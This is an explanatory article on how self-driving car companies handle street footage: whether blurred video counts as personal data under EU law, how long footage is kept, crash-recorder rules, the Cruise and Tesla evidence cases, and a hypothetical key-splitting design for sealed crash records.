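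Companies often pass redacted footage to others, such as labelling contractors, who do not have the originals. The EU's highest court considered a similar situation in *EDPS v SRB*, decided on 4 September 2025. The Single Resolution Board, the EU body that handles failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of the Spanish bank Banco Popular. It sent some of these comments, pseudonymised, to the accountancy firm Deloitte without telling the people who had written them. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees EU institutions, ruled that the board had broken its duty to inform them.

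In its 2025 *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P*, the Court of Justice of the EU held that pseudonymised data are not always personal data for everyone. If a recipient cannot identify the people, the data may not be personal for that recipient. But the Single Resolution Board's duty to tell people who would receive their data depended on whether the board itself could identify them when it collected the data, and it could. The court set aside a lower court's decision in the board's favour and sent the case back. It was applying the data protection law for EU institutions, but the law firm Baker Botts, in *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation*, notes that the GDPR defines personal data identically, so the reasoning carries over.

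Under the ruling, a contractor that receives blurred street footage without originals, locations or dates might be able to treat it as anonymous. The self-driving company could not, and it would still have to tell bystanders who receives their images, however well it blurred them. Video is also harder to anonymise than written comments. Going by the Munich figures, a face-recognition program would get little from heavily blurred heads, but someone at the contractor might recognise a local shopfront or a neighbour's coat.

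A contract that forbids identification, like Uber's, probably helps a company less than it might hope. In the earlier case *Breyer* (2016), the court said a means of identification is not reasonably likely to be used if the law prohibits it or if it would take disproportionate effort. A contract is not a law, though a court might give it some weight. Uber's partners also receive footage with clear faces, which is personal data in any case.

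In November 2025, soon after that year's ruling, the European Commission proposed a new definition of personal data in a package called the Digital Omnibus. Information would not count as personal for an organisation that cannot itself identify the person, even if somebody else could. That would have gone some way towards taking blurred footage out of the GDPR for labelling firms and research partners. Member states resisted, and according to the privacy professionals' association IAPP, a leaked draft of 20 February 2026 from the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, removed the new definition. The digital rights network EDRi welcomed the deletion in *Data Omnibus Analysis Council Compromise text* (2026), but warned that a new recital could still encourage an overly broad interpretation.

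The Council announced its final negotiating position on 21 October 2026. The position keeps the GDPR's existing definition and adds standards for pseudonymisation, White reported the next day in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The Council must still negotiate with the European Parliament, whose members have proposed more than 1,000 amendments, according to *Data Privacy Ranking* by the campaign site GDPR-OMNIBUS. Until the two agree, the 2025 ruling and the existing definition apply, and a company that calls its blurred street footage anonymous must be able to show why nobody could reasonably work out who is in it.

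## How long footage is kept and who can open it after a crash

If street footage can identify people, their privacy depends on how long the company keeps it and who can open it during that time. People outside the company rarely need the recording of an ordinary drive, but after a crash, an injured pedestrian may need footage that also shows dozens of strangers who would rather the company deleted it.

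### What companies promise about ordinary driving

Waymo gives no fixed retention period for footage. It promises not to keep personal information "for longer than reasonably necessary" for the purposes in its policy, but these include improving its products, which has no end date. Waymo is more specific about account details such as names and trip histories, which it keeps while the account is active. That rule doesn't help pedestrians, who have no account.

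The wording resembles California's privacy law, which bars a business from keeping personal information longer than is reasonably necessary for the purpose it disclosed. The business must also state how long it keeps each category of information or, if it cannot, the criteria it uses to decide. Waymo lists criteria such as legal duties, disputes and audits, but does not distinguish street video from billing addresses.

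European regulators may expect more. The GDPR also requires a company to state how long it will keep personal data, or the criteria for deciding. Under the regulators' 2018 guidance on transparency, a general statement that data will be kept as long as necessary is not enough. Their guidelines on video devices advise deleting most security footage within a few days and call for stronger reasons to keep it longer than 72 hours. The regulators had mainly fixed cameras in mind, and training software is a different purpose from catching vandals, but Waymo would still have to explain why it needed a clear image of a London pedestrian for a year instead of a week.

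The yoga studio case, as Carscoops reported it, is one of the few outside clues to how long Waymo keeps footage. The cabin video was gone within about three months but the exterior video was not, so Waymo may keep the two kinds for different periods.

Uber keeps its road recordings "only for as long as necessary" to train and improve self-driving models, or as the law requires. The same wording covers the partner companies that receive the footage. Uber sets no common deletion date for them, so two partners could delete the same clip years apart and both claim to have complied.

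Tesla shortened the retention period for Sentry Mode, a security feature for parked cars, after an inquiry by the Dutch data protection authority. When owners switched the feature on, the outside cameras had filmed continuously and saved an hour of footage at a time. The authority announced in February 2023 that Tesla had changed the feature so that the car would alert the owner's phone when someone touched it, and would record only if the owner had turned recording on. The car would save ten minutes by default and flash its headlights to warn passers-by.

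The authority did not fine Tesla, because it considered each car's owner legally responsible for the filming. A driverless taxi company could not use that defence, since it controls the cars and the recordings. But the case shows that a regulator can get a shorter retention period, a default setting and a warning light without banning the cameras.

### What the law requires companies to save after a crash

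A crash record is the sensor and control data saved from the moments around a collision. The control data include speed, braking and steering, and the sensor data include video of what was in front of the car. Most crash-record laws cover only the control data.

California went further on 28 April 2026, when it approved new driverless-car rules from its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the permits. The agency's announcement, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, lists expanded collision reporting among the changes. The adopted text requires each car to have a separate recorder that captures data from its self-driving sensors for at least 30 seconds before a collision. The recorder must store the data in read-only form, and the company must preserve the data for three years.

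This passage of the rule appears to cover camera recordings, since cameras are among the sensors, though it does not mention video. A separate provision lets the DMV demand images and video from the 30 seconds before a crash. If an officer reports a car for a traffic violation, the agency can also ask for sound and video of the stop.

Keeping the record for three years is long enough for most victims, because an injured adult in California usually has two years to sue. Children have less protection because their two years generally start when they turn 18. A child hit at age eight could sue until age 20, but the company could delete the record when the child was 11, unless it already expected a claim.

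Germany's current Road Traffic Act (Bundesministerium der Justiz, *Straßenverkehrsgesetz*) has separate rules for cars that still need a driver and cars that do not. A car that needs a driver must store its position and the time whenever control passes between the driver and the software, the software asks the driver to take over, or the software develops a fault. The law requires this data to be deleted after six months, or after three years if the car was in a crash.

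The owner of a driverless car in Germany must save 13 kinds of data after crashes, near-crashes, unplanned swerves, faults and interventions by remote staff. They include speed, acceleration, position, weather and any commands sent to the car from outside, but not video. Anyone with a legal claim from a crash can demand the data needed for that claim from the owner, and must delete them once they are no longer needed. The federal transport authority must delete its copy within three years after the car is retired. This part of the law sets no deletion date for the owner.

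The United Nations' Regulation 157, a 2020 rule for cars that steer themselves within a motorway lane, requires an even less detailed record. The car logs events such as switching the system on, asking the driver to take over or detecting a collision, each with a date and time. The log must hold at least 2,500 entries, roughly six months of use, before the car overwrites the oldest. Gwehenberger, Braxmeier and colleagues, at the insurer Allianz's technical centre, list crash and event recording among the 13 important safety topics on which the UN's vehicle regulators need detailed rules for self-driving cars.

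The main American federal rule, the road-safety regulator's Standing General Order, requires companies to file written reports on crashes that meet certain thresholds, but does not require them to preserve recordings. The June 2025 version gives companies five days to report the most serious crashes. California requires companies to send it the same reports in full, and will keep doing so if the federal government cancels its order.

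| Rule | What a car or company must save or report | Does it cover video? | Minimum or maximum period |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, driverless cars | Sensor data from at least 30 seconds before a collision | Apparently; the regulator can also demand it | Keep for three years |
| Germany, driverless cars | 13 kinds of control and status data | No | No fixed date for the owner |
| Germany, cars with a driver | Position and time at handovers and faults | No | Delete after six months, or three years after a crash |
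| UN Regulation 157 | Log of events with dates and times | No | Space for about six months of use |
| US Standing General Order | Written crash report | No duty to save it | None |

China's approach is closer to California's. The transport ministry's December 2023 guidelines for driverless taxis, buses and lorries call for a record of at least 90 seconds before an accident, including 360-degree video of the vehicle's surroundings.

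Ordinary cars often carry an event data recorder, which saves a few seconds of speed and braking data. The American standard requires it to save a record when the car's speed changes by at least 8 kilometres an hour within 150 milliseconds. That threshold suits a crash between two cars, but an impact could kill a pedestrian without triggering the recorder. If a 2,200-kilogram robotaxi hits a 70-kilogram pedestrian at 32 kilometres an hour and carries her along, its speed drops by only about 1 kilometre an hour (32 × 70 / 2,270). The UN's equivalent rule also counts the firing of a pedestrian-protection device, such as a pop-up bonnet. Under a 2015 American law, the recorder's data belong to the car's owner or lessee, so the person the car hit generally needs the owner's consent or a court order to see them.

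### Cruise's missing seconds

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman, threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, and fled. The Cruise car also hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet beneath it.

Cruise met the DMV the next day. In its suspension order of 24 October, the agency said that the video it had seen ended at the car's first stop, and that Cruise had not disclosed the second movement. The DMV learned of the second movement from another government agency, asked for the rest of the footage and received it on 13 October. Cruise maintained that it had played the full video. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate concluded that staff had meant to show all of it, but poor internet connections probably stopped some officials from seeing it clearly. Staff had also failed to describe the dragging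 aloud.

Cruise's early written reports to the federal road-safety regulator left out the dragging, and in September 2024 the company agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. Two months later it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and accepted a $500,000 criminal fine.

California's 30-second minimum covers only the time before impact, so it would not have guaranteed a record of the dragging, which mattered most. Under the DMV's 2026 rules, the agency can request photographs and videos of an incident without the 30-second limit, and a credible report from the public is enough reason to ask. It can suspend a company's permit if the company fails to answer or submits misleading information. These rules only partly make up for the short minimum, because the agency could not obtain footage of the dragging if the recorder stopped at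 the impact.

Officials did not need to recognise the woman to see that the car had dragged her, so a blurred video would have served them just as well, as long as it was complete.

### The Tesla data that surfaced years later

On 25 April 2019, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, ran through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, while the driver was reaching for his dropped phone. The car hit a parked Chevrolet and killed a bystander standing beside the Chevrolet, Naibel Benavides Leon. Another bystander, Dillon Angulo, was badly injured.

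Within about three minutes of the crash, the car had uploaded a "collision snapshot" to Tesla's servers and deleted its own copy. The snapshot included video, control data and a record of what Autopilot had detected. Police asked Tesla for crash data but did not receive the snapshot, and Tesla later told the victims' lawyers that it could not find one. The lawyers' experts copied the memory of the car's computer and found traces of the deleted file, which showed that the car had uploaded it. Tesla then found the snapshot on its servers. Its lawyers accepted that the company had handled the matter badly but denied it had hidden anything on purpose.

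In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami held Tesla one-third responsible in *Benavides v. Tesla* and awarded about $243 million against it, including $200 million in punitive damages. The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026. The jury had other evidence, including how Tesla had marketed Autopilot, so the missing data alone does not explain the verdict.

The victims found the file only because the car had not deleted it securely. Computers commonly delete a file by marking its space as free, which leaves the contents in place until something overwrites them. If the car had encrypted the snapshot and then destroyed the key, the experts might have recovered nothing. Secure deletion on the car protects bystanders from a thief, but it can leave the company with the only readable copy of evidence against it.

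### Encryption and the people who hold the keys

Encryption scrambles a file so that only someone with the right key, a long secret number, can read it. A company that promises to encrypt its footage usually means it does so at three stages, with different keys.

The car's computer encrypts everything it writes to its drive. The key typically sits in a security chip, which releases it when the car starts up normally. A thief who pulls out the drive gets scrambled data, but software running on the car can read the footage, as can anyone who takes control of that software.

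Before uploading footage, the car verifies that it has connected to the company's real server. The car and server encrypt the upload with a temporary key that they discard afterwards, so someone intercepting the mobile traffic learns nothing useful. Because the server decrypts the footage when it arrives, this encryption does not protect bystanders from the company.

A common way to protect archived clips is to encrypt each one with its own data key and then encrypt the data keys with a master key. The master key stays inside a separate, heavily protected service. When an engineer asks to open a clip, the service checks their permission, decrypts that clip's data key and records the request. The company can make a clip unreadable by destroying its data key, even if copies of the encrypted file survive in backups.

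Who holds the keys to encrypted recordings matters more than how strong the encryption is. Uber's notice does not identify who holds the keys to its recordings. Storing European footage on European servers gives little protection if staff outside Europe can use the keys.

A company that trains on its archive has to open it constantly, which makes very strict rules for using the decryption keys impractical. It might open a crash record only two or three times, so it could restrict access to that record much more tightly without slowing its engineers down.

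German law leaves much of this to the manufacturer. The ordinance on driverless cars, reproduced by Verkehrslexikon, requires the manufacturer to write a security plan for the car's data store and assess the privacy risks. It lets the authorities use the stored data only to check that the operator is meeting its permit conditions, although the Road Traffic Act separately gives claimants a right to the data. For cars with drivers, ADAC, Germany's largest motoring club, pointed out in 2019 that nobody had settled where to store the data or how entitled people would get access to them. The Act still leaves the place and method of storage to a ministerial regulation.

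### An illustration of a stricter design

The following design is hypothetical. It combines familiar techniques to show how a company could preserve evidence without being able to open it alone.

A robotaxi keeps the last 60 seconds of sensor data in a buffer, continually replacing old data with new. If nothing happens, the buffer holds no data on a pedestrian a minute after the car passes her. If the car hits a cyclist, rolls forward and stops 20 seconds later, it locks the buffer and keeps recording until a minute after it has stopped. This would have captured the dragging in the Cruise case. The car locks the buffer when its software detects contact or remote staff send a command, because the change in speed might be too small to trigger the lock.

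The record lasts 140 seconds and would take up about 54 gigabytes at the 1.4 terabytes an hour that Liu and colleagues cite for a self-driving car. Uploading it over a mobile connection at 100 megabits a second would take about 73 minutes, so the car would need to protect its copy from fire and tampering in the meantime. It could send a small, compressed version first.

Before uploading the record, the car calculates its digital fingerprint, a short code that would change if anyone altered the file. The car signs the fingerprint and sends it to the regulator within seconds. If the company later produced a video with the end cut off, the fingerprint would not match. The car then encrypts the record and splits the key into three shares, one each for the company, the regulator and an independent custodian. Any two of the three holders can open the record together. The injured cyclist cannot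 receive a share at that point because his identity isn't known, so the custodian has to act on requests from victims.

The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to split a key like this in 1979. Suppose the key is 7. The car picks a random number, say 5, and calculates 7 + 5*x* for *x* = 1, 2 and 3, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 17. The results are 12, 0 and 5, which go to the company, the regulator and the custodian.

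If the company and the custodian cooperate, they have the values at *x* = 1 and *x* = 3, which are 12 and 5. The change from 12 to 5 is −7, which is the same as 10 when only remainders after dividing by 17 count. That is 5 for each of the two steps, so subtracting 5 from 12 gives the key, 7. The company cannot learn anything about the key from 12 alone, because each possible key from 0 to 16 would fit some choice of random number. A real system would use numbers dozens of digits long.

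On the twelfth day, the cyclist's lawyer asks the custodian for the record. The custodian checks that the client was in the crash, and the regulator supplies the second share. A log records who opened the file, when and why. Each entry includes a fingerprint of the one before, so removing an entry would break the chain. The lawyer receives a copy in which everyone except those involved is blurred, and the sealed original is left unchanged. With 29 cameras at ten frames a second, the record has 40,600 frames, and FM-Anonymize would take about 34 hours to redact them on one graphics card.

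The company's engineers need quicker access, because the fault that caused the crash could soon cause another. They could start work immediately with unsealed control data and ask the custodian for the images the same day.

After three years the custodian and the regulator automatically destroy their shares, unless a court or an open claim requires them to wait. The company's share is then useless, even if the company still has it. But this works only if the company has no other copy of the footage. A hard stop is the sort of event that triggers an upload for training, so the design would have to keep crash footage out of the training archive.

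Parts of this exist already. California requires a read-only record, kept for three years, but does not require companies to split the keys or log access. *Block4Forensic*, a 2018 proposal by Mumin Cebe and colleagues at Florida International University, would let carmakers, insurers and police share a tamper-resistant ledger of digital fingerprints, with the detailed data stored elsewhere. In American aviation, government investigators, not the airline, take charge of the recorders after a major accident. The law generally bars them from publishing cockpit audio, though they may release a transcript.

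None of these matches the whole design, which also has drawbacks. Someone has to pay the custodian and decide which requests are genuine. The regulator and the custodian could also agree to open a record they should not, and the log would reveal this only afterwards.

### Deletion before anyone asks

A short buffer works best when the robotaxi itself is in the crash. If another driver hits a cyclist 30 metres ahead and flees, nothing has touched the robotaxi, and the only good footage of the fleeing car may be overwritten within a minute. A company could reduce this risk by training its software to lock the buffer when it detects a collision nearby. Supporters of collection limits might object, because this would also give police more recordings of other people's accidents.

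Keeping footage longer gives investigators more time, but it also leaves the company with more video of everyone else. In the earlier example of a fleet of 800 cars, a woman who walks to and from work five days a week would be filmed on about 74% of her walks. If the company kept everything for 30 days, it would have video of about 32 of her walks at any time. If it kept footage for three working days, it would have video of four or five. Thirty days would probably have been enough for the Chandler detective who sought Waymo's video of a black Jeep in 2019, but not for the San Francisco police in the yoga studio case.

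American courts can punish a company for losing electronic evidence, but generally only if it should have expected a lawsuit. Under Rule 37(e) of the federal civil procedure rules, the court can order measures to repair the harm if the company failed to take reasonable steps to preserve the data and nobody can replace them. It can tell jurors to assume that the data were unfavourable only if the company meant to deprive the other side of them. Routine deletion after a week would usually be acceptable under this rule if nobody had complained, so a company that expects trouble has some reason to choose a short retention period and justify it as protecting privacy.

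Victims can write to the company and ask it to preserve the footage, but they have to know it exists. Federal law requires phone and internet companies to preserve records for 90 days when the government asks, and the government can renew the request. This law probably does not cover a taxi company's street video, and private citizens cannot use it. Article 18 of the GDPR is more helpful because it lets people ask a company to keep data about them that it would otherwise delete, if they need the data for a legal claim.

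A company could offer everyone something similar with a form that prevents footage from a given place and time from being deleted, without anyone opening it. An injured cyclist could submit one from the hospital, and the police would still need a warrant to see the footage. Someone could abuse the form to preserve a record of a rival's or former partner's movements, so each hold should expire within weeks unless a lawyer, court or regulator confirms it.

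### Legal holds and the people in the background

A legal hold suspends normal deletion of footage that may matter in a lawsuit or investigation. A hold can last far longer than any of the periods above. More than six years passed between the Key Largo crash and the verdict, and an appeal can add more. Bystanders in the footage would stay on file the whole time, probably without knowing.

Suppose a company seals 1,000 crash records a year, each showing 20 recognisable strangers. If it kept each record for three years, it would hold images of up to 60,000 people at any time. Putting 5% of the records on hold for three more years would add 150 records, showing up to 3,000 people. The holds would affect far fewer people than the ordinary period, but would keep their images for six years instead of three.

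Broad holds are more worrying. In May 2025 a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted, in a copyright lawsuit brought by news organisations. The order covered conversations from millions of people who had no part in the dispute, and the duty to keep new ones lasted until September. A lawyer who wanted to show that a robotaxi often misjudged cyclists could similarly ask a court to preserve every recording of a cyclist. The company would have to keep whatever the court ordered, even if it had promised in its privacy policy to delete the footage.

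Courts can narrow requests to preserve footage. A judge could limit a hold to certain crashes, dates or software versions, and ask the lawyers every six months whether they still need the footage. The company could also keep a redacted copy of the background and destroy the unredacted one, if both sides agreed that nobody in the background was a possible witness. The two sides may not know this early on. A man waiting at a bus stop may be the only person who saw whether the light was red, and if his face were blurred, nobody could find him.
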